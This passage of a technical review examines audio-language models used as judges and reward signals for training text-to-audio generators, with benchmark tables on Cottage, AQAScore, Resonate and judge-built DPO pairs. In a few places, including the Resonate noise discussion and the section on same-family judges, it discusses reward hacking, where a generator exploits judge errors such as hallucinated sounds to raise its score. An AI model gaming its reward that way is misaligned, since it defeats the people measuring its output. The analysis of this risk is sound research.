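Suppose one of clip i's ratings is 3.6, clip j's average is 3.0, and the variances are 0.16 and 0.20. The difference of 0.6 is one standard deviation, so p_k is 0.84. The reward is 0.92 if listeners preferred clip i and 0.40 if they preferred clip j. Widely scattered ratings move p_k towards 0.5, where the reward is 0.71 whichever clip listeners preferred. Each rating's reward is the average over its comparisons with all the other clips in the batch, plus one point if the answer has the required format.

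The batch comparisons probably pair clips from different prompts most of the time, and Lin and colleagues report no accuracy on same-prompt pairs. These are their Spearman correlations for relevance across whole test sets, with every audio-language model reasoning first:

| Scorer | XACLE | RELATE | PAM | Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.488 | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.489 | 0.423 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
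| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.300 | 0.193 | 0.230 | 0.339 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.153 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.374 | 0.256 | 0.353 | 0.444 |
| Cottage, first stage only | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.590 | 0.531 |
| Cottage | 0.652 | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.602 |

Cottage leads on all four sets, including PAM and Clotho, which contributed no training data. The second stage added 0.07 to 0.08 on each set. On XACLE, Cottage's Pearson correlation of 0.685 roughly equals the competition winner's 0.687.

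The comparison leaves out AQAScore, which uses the model's probability of answering "yes". In the January test, this method reached 0.556 on RELATE and 0.589 on PAM using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with no training on ratings. The first stage of Cottage's training, which used ten thousand rated clips, did no better than this. The finished judge beat AQAScore by 0.035 on RELATE and 0.074 on PAM. Anyone who needs only a score gets most of the benefit from AQAScore, which is simpler.

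Three people compared Cottage's explanations with those of other models on 50 clips from PAM, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the one that better reflected the audio and human perception. Excluding ties, they preferred Cottage's relevance explanations in 75.7% of comparisons with the original Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 55.1% of comparisons with Cottage's own first stage. With at most 150 judgments per comparison, the second result could be due to chance. They also preferred Cottage to Gemini 3.1 Pro on relevance, though Lin and colleagues describe this comparison as particularly competitive. The test doesn't count false statements, so a preferred explanation may still contain some.

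### Answers that follow the prompt instead of the audio

Lin and colleagues show several cases in which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B described content from the prompt as if it were in the clip. In one case, the prompt was for a loud motor that speeds up, cuts out and slowly stops, but the clip contains only a steady drone. Listeners rated it 2.10 out of 5. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rated it 4.50 and described a motor that started loudly, slowed down and stopped. Cottage rated it 1.80 and explained that the hum never changed.

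Another prompt describes a bug that chirps once and then repeatedly, but the clip has continuous chirping from the start. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B incorrectly wrote that the description doesn't mention a single chirp, and again gave a score of 4.50, compared with the listeners' 2.00. For a prompt about ducks, wind and faint splashes, it reported wind and splashes in a clip that had only the ducks.

A generator trained on such ratings could leave out the wind and splashes without losing any reward. The examples don't show how common this fault is, but Mao and colleagues measured error rates on a related task, reasoning about questions on audio. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B omitted 57.4% of the sounds needed for the answer, and 29.6% of the sounds it mentioned were absent or misidentified. Gemini 3 Pro both described the recordings and checked the reasoning, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

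Kulkarni and colleagues tested how models use text and audio when given both. They asked which of four sounds starts first, ends last or lasts longest in a recording, where guessing gives 25%. When asked which sound starts first, Audio Flamingo 3 was right 60.4% of the time with the audio alone and 71.6% with only a short general caption, but adding the audio to the caption lowered its accuracy to 67.2%. The captions in that test were true, whereas a judge's prompt may describe sounds that the generator failed to produce.

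Increasing the model's total attention to audio helped less than redistributing attention within the audio. For Audio Flamingo 3, the best setting for increasing total attention to audio corrected 15.8% of wrong answers on average, while sharpening the distribution of attention among the audio tokens corrected 20.5%. Doing this in every layer also made many correct answers wrong, but adjusting a single well-chosen layer raised average accuracy for two models from 55.9% to 59.1%.

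Audio-language models seem less prone to inventing sounds when they answer yes-or-no questions. Kuan and colleagues used this format to compare a true caption with a copy in which some nouns had been changed to name sounds that weren't in the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the true caption 98.7% of the time on AudioCaps and 98.0% on Clotho, compared with 91.8% and 82.2% for the best CLAP checkpoint. However, the test only measured how well the models compare captions, not clips.

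Judges of generated music make some use of the audio. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) tested five judges against expert ratings. With the audio removed, their correlations with experts' text-match ratings were between 0.02 and 0.07. Knowing only which prompts tend to get good ratings would give a correlation of 0.19, so the judges weren't relying on the prompt in that way. The audio's benefit for judging quality was less certain. The instruction was also tried in two other wordings, and for each judge the benefit could have been zero under at least one of them.

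### Timing and counting

The models in Kulkarni and colleagues' test often got timing wrong, even without a caption. The three tasks were to pick the sound that started first, ended last or lasted longest, each by a margin of at least a second. The two best models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, were right between 57% and 60% of the time. Qwen2-Audio's results on all three tasks were identical to two decimal places with real recordings and with silence. It may have ignored the recordings, or they may never have reached it, so its results are weak evidence of how well it judges timing.

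*AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested duration and counting with synthetic clips. In each test, the model received five clips labeled with numbers and had to work out what the numbers meant to label a new clip. Only exact answers counted as correct.

| Task | Guessing | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 1 to 8 percussive hits in silence | 12.5% | 35.3% | 68.3% | 36.0% |
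| Count hits mixed with animal sounds | 12.5% | 26.0% | 29.7% | 26.0% |
| Length of a noise, 1 to 20 seconds | 5.0% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 7.0% |

Some of these errors may come from failing to work out the rule rather than from miscounting. But Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell by more than half when animal sounds were present, even though the rule was the same. A judge would face similar conditions if it had to count barks while a car passed. A judge asked "Are there two barks?" might do better, since it wouldn't have to work out the task.

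The duration test is stricter than most prompts require, because it counts an estimate of 11 seconds for a 12-second noise as wrong. The result still suggests that these models would give unreliable rewards for prompts that specify exact lengths.

### Comparing two clips at once

A developer can also give a judge both clips of a pair and ask which fits the prompt better. Kuan and colleagues found this less accurate than scoring each clip separately by yes-probability. On RELATE pairs, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 61.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 73.6% to 44.5%, below chance, for Audio Flamingo 3.

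*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on sounds that Tango had generated from Audio-Alpaca prompts. Each pair of clips came with a written criterion, which could be something other than adherence to the prompt. The models wrote a critique of both clips before choosing one.

| Model | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.8% |
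| GPT-4o-Audio | 53.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 54.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 66.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of these models were of little use for the task. The last is Jin and colleagues' own model, which they built by training MiniCPM-o 2.6 to score each answer separately. Its preference data covered text, images and video but no audio. The improvement suggests that the original model had difficulty making and expressing comparisons, not only recognizing sounds.

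When an audio-language model compares two clips, their order can change its answer. The best evidence comes from speech. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, gave models the same two recordings in both orders. When asked which person spoke faster, GPT-4o-Audio chose whichever recording came second in both orders in 49.2% of cases. It was more consistent when judging which spoken answer had better content, making the same choice in both orders in 89.8% of cases.

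The order of the two recordings affected judgments of synthetic speech's naturalness more when the recordings had closer ratings. If the same holds for sound effects, order would matter most for the nearly identical clips that a generator makes from one prompt. Running each comparison in both orders and discarding pairs with conflicting answers would remove the inconsistent labels, but it would double the number of comparisons. Manakul and colleagues also found that judges preferred longer spoken answers when people had rated the answers equal. This preference matters less for sound generators that produce clips of a fixed length.

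Scoring clips one at a time avoids the order effect. But in speech, Manakul and colleagues found comparisons more reliable than separate ratings, the opposite of the RELATE result. The difference may arise because the separate scores on RELATE were the model's probabilities of answering "yes", not written ratings. Joining the two recordings into a single audio file raised GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy from 46.0% to 66.0% at matching pronunciations, but only from 46.9% to 54.2% on speaking rate.

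### How far newer models have improved

The basic failures were more severe in 2024. In *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, Kuan and Lee (2024) asked models whether a sound was present in each of two versions of a clip, one with the sound and one without. Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" 92% of the time and was right on 54.4% of questions. Asking it to describe the clip before it received the question raised its accuracy to 67.1%. On questions about the order of sounds, built from CompA's clips, no model in the study answered both versions correctly more than a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

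Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 52.0% on CompA's order test, much better than the 2024 models, though part of the difference comes from the scoring. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only has to give "yes" a higher probability for the right clip, while the 2024 models had to answer "yes" for one clip and "no" for the other. A model that tends to answer "yes" for both clips fails the older test but can still rank them correctly.

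Progress since then has been uneven. Qwen3-Omni counts isolated sounds about twice as accurately as Qwen2.5-Omni but is hardly better when other sounds overlap them. Of the models Mao and colleagues tracked, the open ones lost accuracy as their reasoning got longer, but the two commercial ones didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest general model in these judging tests, reasons before rating and still agrees with listeners better than LAION-CLAP on XACLE and Clotho. Its lead on RELATE is only 0.012, and it is behind on PAM. Its yes-probabilities might do better, since using yes-probabilities helped the open models so much, but Lin and colleagues tested only its written ratings.

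## Training sound generators on judges' feedback

Two 2026 studies trained sound generators on feedback from an open audio-language model. Each also trained the same generator with CLAP, so the two kinds of reward can be compared directly. For Resonate, published in March, Li and colleagues rewarded each clip with a single score, the model's probability of answering yes, and trained with GRPO. In July, Kuan (also the first author of AQAScore) and colleagues asked a judge about each sound and about the order of the sounds, then used its answers to build preference pairs for DPO.

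### Adding randomness to a flow-matching sampler

GRPO needs random steps, which an ordinary flow-matching sampler lacks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added them for image generators in *Flow-GRPO*, and Resonate uses their method.

Let t run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished audio), and let v be the direction that the network predicts from audio to noise. An ordinary step of size h is

x_next = x − h·v

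The randomized step is

x_next = x − h·v − h·(σ²/2t)·n + σ√h·z

where n = x + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the original noise, z is fresh random noise, and σ = a√(t/(1 − t)). The setting a controls the amount of randomness. The third term removes a little extra of the old noise to make room for the new. If the steps are small enough, the randomized sampler produces the same range of clips as the ordinary one.

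Suppose one number in the compressed clip is 0.60 halfway through generation, the predicted direction is 1.0, a is 0.7 and the sampler takes 25 equal steps. The ordinary step gives 0.56. In the randomized step, σ is 0.7 and the estimated noise is 1.1, so the average next value is 0.538, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The sampler might draw 0.68. If the finished clip then scores above its group's average, training moves the average next value from 0.538 towards 0.68. Moving it to 0.55 would make that draw 1.08 times as likely. GRPO multiplies this ratio by the clip's advantage and gives no credit for increases beyond a set limit, so that one clip cannot change the generator too much in a single update.

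With too little randomness, the generator tries few alternatives. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, the reward rose slowly when the noise level a was 0.1 and much faster when it was 0.7. Raising a to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and higher levels degraded the images so much that they received no reward. Li and colleagues also got their best result at 0.7, with a judge score of 0.737 compared with 0.732 at 0.9.

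Li and colleagues say that too much noise can easily lead to reward hacking. More noise produces more unusual clips during training, and some of these may score higher than they should. But the small drop in the evaluation judge's score, from 0.737 to 0.732, isn't clear evidence of hacking. Li and colleagues don't report the training reward, so readers can't check whether it rose while the judge's score fell.

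Their penalty for drifting from the original generator has a weight of 0.04. The image experiments show why such a penalty can matter. Liu and colleagues rewarded a generator for drawing the right objects in the right numbers and positions, which raised its accuracy from 63% to 95% with or without a penalty. An automatic picture-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. The penalty made training take longer, but they found that its effect differed from that of stopping early. When they instead rewarded predicted human preference without a penalty, different starting noises led to nearly identical pictures. Neither of the two sound studies tests whether clips generated from the same prompt become more alike.

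### Resonate: one question per clip

Resonate has 470 million parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it on about 3.7 million captioned clips, or 10,000 hours of audio, then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on AudioCaps prompts. The reward is the judge's probability of answering "yes", which Kuan and colleagues had introduced as AQAScore two months earlier. The judge needs to generate only one token per clip.

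The reward came from Qwen2.5-Omni, and the judge score used for evaluation came from the newer Qwen3-Omni. The CLAP scores came from Microsoft's CLAP model. All results in the table are averages over 1,500 TTA-Bench prompts, many of which describe several sounds.

| Further training | CLAP score | Judge score | Predicted production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.651 | 5.923 |
| DPO | 0.462 | 0.676 | 5.924 |
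| GRPO on CLAP | 0.479 | 0.711 | 6.063 |
| GRPO on the judge | 0.476 | 0.737 | 6.064 |
| AudioCaps recordings, then GRPO on the judge | 0.472 | 0.728 | 5.883 |

Each reward produced the larger gain on its own kind of measure. Training on CLAP raised the judge score 70% as much as training on the judge did, and training on the judge raised the CLAP score 86% as much as training on CLAP did. Li and colleagues conclude that the judge gives more informative feedback and leads to better sound, but production quality was practically the same with either reward. The audio's predicted usefulness was higher with the judge, at 5.328 compared with 5.276 for CLAP.

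The judge's 0.026 lead over CLAP comes from a single comparison with no reported uncertainty. Differences between generators can be much larger. MeanAudio, an earlier generator whose design Resonate follows, scored 0.729 without GRPO, so reward training moved Resonate from well below MeanAudio to slightly above it.

Li and colleagues don't compare the clips with reference recordings, so it is unclear whether CLAP training had the side effect that Gu and colleagues found.

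The table also shows GRPO far ahead of DPO, but the DPO result is for a single setting, and the paper doesn't describe repeated rounds with fresh clips. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GRPO would beat a well-run DPO procedure.

In the listening test, ten audio experts rated ten clips from 1 to 5. Average relevance rose from 3.37 before GRPO to 3.83 after, and average quality rose from 3.44 to 3.86. TangoFlux scored 3.66 for relevance. Ratings of the same clip aren't independent, and ten clips are a small sample of possible prompts, so these results are weaker evidence than 100 independent ratings of each version would be. With that many independent ratings, the standard error of the gain in relevance would be about 0.12, and the gain of 0.46 would be hard to attribute to chance.

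The experts didn't rate the version trained on CLAP, so the listening test is evidence that GRPO with a judge improves this generator, but not that the judge is a better reward than CLAP. The test also doesn't separate whether events are present from whether they occur in the right order.

### Separate questions about events and order

Kuan and colleagues started with the version of TangoFlux that preceded its CLAP-ranked training. Their prompts came from AudioCaps captions that describe several events and from templates that list sounds in order, such as one that introduces three sounds with "starts with", "shifts to" and "ends with".

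For each generated clip, the judge marks every sound in the prompt as present or absent. The *presence score* is the share marked present. The judge also ranks the sounds by when they occur, and the *order score* is Kendall's correlation between this ranking and the order in the prompt.

A clip can be the better half of a pair only if both scores are 1, the maximum. The worse clip either lacks at least one sound or has all of them in the wrong order. For the prompt with the dog and the car, the rules would work as follows if the judge made no mistakes:

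| Clip | Presence score | Order score | Use in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud dog, no car | 0.5 | Not needed | Worse |
| Dog, then car | 1 | 1 | Better |
| Car, then dog | 1 | −1 | Worse |
| Dog, then car, both faint under hiss | 1 | 1 | Better |

These rules rank the hissy clip above the one with the loud dog, reversing CLAP's earlier ranking. They reward the generator for keeping the car sound but not for removing the hiss. Unlike the T2A-Feedback pipeline, they don't require the system to separate the clip into individual sounds.

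The rules produce fewer pairs from difficult prompts, because a prompt yields a pair only if at least one of its clips is fully correct. Before training, 32.8% of the generator's clips for three-sound prompts and 7.6% of those for four-sound prompts were fully correct, according to the evaluation judge. If all prompts with the same number of sounds were equally difficult and the generator made five clips for each, 86% of three-sound prompts and 33% of four-sound prompts would yield at least one correct clip. The real shares would probably be lower, because some prompts are harder than others.

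### Checking the judges' answers

Three people checked 150 clips made by several generators. They listened for each sound and, if they found all of them, wrote down the order. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 89.8% of individual sounds, and its agreement with people on order was 93.5%. Its presence scores correlated with theirs at 0.85 (Pearson), so its high agreement didn't come from always answering "yes".

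The more sounds a clip has, the more likely a judge is to get at least one wrong. If errors were independent, a judge that is right about 89.8% of sounds would be right about every sound in 72% of three-sound clips and 65% of four-sound clips. The figure for order covers only clips in which all the sounds were present, which are probably the clearer ones.

Kuan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to build the training pairs and the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to evaluate the results. They also tested both judges on clips assembled from recordings, where every sound was present in a known order. The table shows how often each judge recognized all the sounds and got their order right.

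| Number of sounds | 3B judge, used for training | 7B judge, used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 85.3% | 89.1% |
| Three | 66.2% | 77.5% |
| Four | 43.2% | 57.6% |

If generated clips are about as easy to judge as these recordings, the training judge would reject 57% of correct four-sound clips. Some of those clips could become the worse clip in a pair, which would train the generator away from correct audio. The evaluation judge's errors also affect the reported results, since a generator that made perfect four-sound clips would score about 58% rather than 100%.

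These tests mainly show how often the judges miss sounds that are there. A judge used as a reward also has to notice when a sound is missing. The check on generated clips is better evidence of whether the judges can do this, but the agreement figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

### Results by number of events

The next table shows the percentage of clips in which the 7B judge detected every sound in the right order. All versions start from the same generator. S3Bench, which Kuan and colleagues introduced in this study, has 1,200 story-like prompts with two to four sounds, including 200 with overlapping sounds. The three columns before it use simpler prompts that list the sounds in sequence.

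| Further training | AudioCaps | Two sounds | Three sounds | Four sounds | S3Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 7.6 | 35.3 |
| BATON's human labels | 69.1 | 72.7 | 34.5 | 8.3 | 35.5 |
| Audio-Alpaca | 68.8 | 78.5 | 40.9 | 11.7 | 44.1 |
| Pairs ranked by CLAP | 68.3 | 76.7 | 37.3 | 10.2 | 41.3 |
| Pairs ranked by captions | 68.0 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 9.5 | 40.8 |
| Judge's accepted clips only | 67.1 | 78.9 | 37.1 | 10.1 | 43.2 |
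| Pairs from the judge's separate answers | 71.0 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 18.4 | 49.9 |

The judge's pairs gave the best result in every column. With three sounds, CLAP ranking raised the share of fully correct clips by 4.5 percentage points, while the judge's pairs raised it by 22.2. With four sounds, the judge's pairs more than doubled the share, but only to 18.4%. Most four-sound clips probably still had something wrong, even allowing for the evaluation judge's errors.

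In this study, CLAP achieved only 20% of the judge's gain with three sounds, compared with 70% in Resonate. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because a yes-probability can rise when one more sound becomes audible, while a clip counts as fully correct only if it has every sound in the right order. But when Kuan and colleagues counted individual sounds in the three-sound clips, CLAP still achieved only a third of the judge's gain. The training methods, prompts and questions also differ, so the studies don't give a single figure for how much better judges are.

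The CLAP comparison changes how the researchers build the pairs while keeping the generator and training method the same. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the scorer, because the judge's rules require a correct clip in every pair, whereas CLAP ranking always uses the highest-scoring clip, however bad it is. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore come from leaving out prompts with no good clip.

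For the version ranked by captions, the audio-language model described each clip and a text model measured how similar the description was to the prompt. This version did about as well as CLAP, even though it used an audio-language model. A short caption can leave out a sound, and similarity between two sentences has some of the same weaknesses as similarity between text and audio. So how researchers question the model seems to matter as much as which model they choose.

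The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate caption-based reward for a generator of speech, music and sound effects. A language model compares the caption with the prompt four times, and the average rating becomes the reward. The developers discard groups of clips whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.02, which keeps GRPO from magnifying tiny differences in reward. For speech, they multiply the rating by a measure of word accuracy, so a fitting style cannot make up for unintelligible words. Their evaluation covers speech but not sound effects, so it doesn't show how well this reward works for the presence or order of sound events.

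Training only on clips the judge accepted was also less effective than training on pairs. On AudioCaps, it didn't raise the share of fully correct clips, and the Fréchet distance from real recordings rose from 19.92 to 26.45. The rejected clips apparently provide useful information about what to avoid.

The main results use one round of training. When Kuan and colleagues repeated the process with new clips, the results improved for three or four rounds and then leveled off. Reusing the original pairs made the generator worse after the second round, much as Hung and colleagues had found with CLAP ranking. This suggests that the weak DPO result in Resonate may be due more to old pairs than to DPO itself.

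### What CLAP ranking taught TangoFlux

The released TangoFlux went through five rounds of CLAP ranking. Kuan and colleagues tested it alongside the version from before those rounds, so the comparison can show what the rounds changed. They scored the order of sounds only on clips where the judge found every sound.

| Prompts | All sounds present, before and after | Correct order among those clips, before and after |
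|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 84.8% → 87.4% | 85.2% → 85.7% |
| Two sounds | 77.9% → 85.9% | 92.4% → 94.3% |
| Three sounds | 48.3% → 61.4% | 67.9% → 65.2% |
| Four sounds | 24.0% → 33.2% | 31.7% → 34.9% |
| S3Bench | 43.7% → 57.0% | 82.3% → 80.6% |

CLAP ranking clearly helped the generator include more of the requested sounds. The judge's result is better evidence of this than a higher CLAP score, because the judge uses a different method from CLAP. It also answers part of the question that the TangoFlux listening test left open by using a single relevance rating for both the presence and order of sounds.

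Training didn't consistently improve the order of sounds. The share of clips in the right order fell slightly with three sounds and on S3Bench, but the generator may not have got worse at ordering, because only complete clips counted and training changed which clips were complete. Suppose every three-sound prompt that had a complete clip before training still had one afterwards, and 67.9% of those clips were still in the right order. The overall figure would fall to 65.2% if about 55% of the newly complete clips were in the right order. A lower figure for the new clips would be unsurprising, because they probably come from harder prompts.

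The share of all clips that had every sound but in the wrong order avoids some of this difficulty. With three sounds, this share rose from 15.5% to 21.4% after CLAP ranking but fell to 14.1% after training on the judge's pairs, even though more clips had all three sounds. Training on the judge's pairs therefore seems to have helped the model put sounds in the right order as well as include them. Among clips with all three sounds, the share in the right order rose to 79.6%.

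The original generator also matters. Before any preference training, TangoFlux put the sounds in the right order in 67.9% of its complete three-sound clips. Tango 2 did so in only 27.3%, although it had already trained on pairs meant to teach order. Differences in design and ordinary training data can evidently affect results more than the choice of reward does.

The released TangoFlux is also a stronger baseline than the version with one round of CLAP ranking. It got 40.0% of three-sound clips and 45.4% of S3Bench clips fully right, compared with 55.0% and 49.9% for the judge-trained version. On S3Bench, the two were close on event presence (57.0% and 59.2%), and more of the judge-trained version's lead came from getting the order of events right.

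### Judges from the same family

Both studies use one judge for training and a different one for evaluation, but all of these judges belong to the Qwen family. A larger or newer model can correct some of the training judge's mistakes but may share others.

Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes reports sounds that are in the prompt but not in the clip. If both judges make this error, a generator can leave out a requested sound, such as a car, and still improve on both scores. Neither study reports such a case, but their automatic results would be unlikely to reveal one.

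Generators trained with the judge also improved on CLAP, which would be less likely if they were exploiting errors specific to Qwen. In the July study, the CLAP score rose from 0.365 to 0.375 with the judge's pairs and to 0.379 with CLAP ranking. In Resonate, judge training raised the CLAP score almost as much as CLAP training did. But CLAP scores barely reflect the order of sounds, so they can't be used to confirm the gains in ordering.

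Kuan and colleagues could also have scored the trained generators with Audio Flamingo 3, which would have shown whether the generators' gains in ordering sounds held up outside the Qwen family. Audio Flamingo 3 found every sound in only 42.7% of real AudioCaps clips, compared with 81.7% for the 7B judge. But when it did find them all, it got the order right in 80.0% of clips, compared with 75.4% for the 7B judge.

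In music, Wang and colleagues used Music Flamingo and two Qwen models as raters to test whether their results depended on a single rater. Adding a different model is a better safeguard than changing the size of the same one. Lin and colleagues still advise combining any automatic judge with regular human evaluation, because a generator may overfit to the judge.

### What listeners add

The July study includes the most useful human test of the two rewards. Three people rated 50 clips drawn from AudioCaps and S3Bench prompts, on scales from 1 to 5:

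| Further training | Relevance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| Pairs ranked by CLAP | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Pairs from the judge's separate answers | 4.28 | 3.39 |

Judge training raised relevance by 0.89 points and CLAP ranking by 0.16, while quality hardly changed. The gain from judge training makes it unlikely that the generator was only exploiting errors shared by the Qwen models. The judge also did better than CLAP on a measure that neither reward controls. The paper does not report uncertainty for these averages, but the 0.73-point difference between the two trained versions is large for this scale.

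The test compares one round of judge training with one round of CLAP ranking. It doesn't include the released TangoFlux, whose five rounds brought it closer to the judge-trained version on the automatic scores. It also doesn't compare the July method with Resonate, so no listening test has shown whether separate questions work better than a single yes-probability.

The listeners gave each clip a single relevance rating, so their ratings do not directly confirm the gain in order. The 150-clip check did ask people about order, but it pooled clips from several generators and did not separately report agreement between people and the judge for the judge-trained one. Agreement could be lower for that generator because training also favors clips that the judge accepts by mistake. If people labeled the presence and order of sounds in clips from before and after training, their labels would measure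 both the real improvement and the judge's errors on the trained generator's clips.
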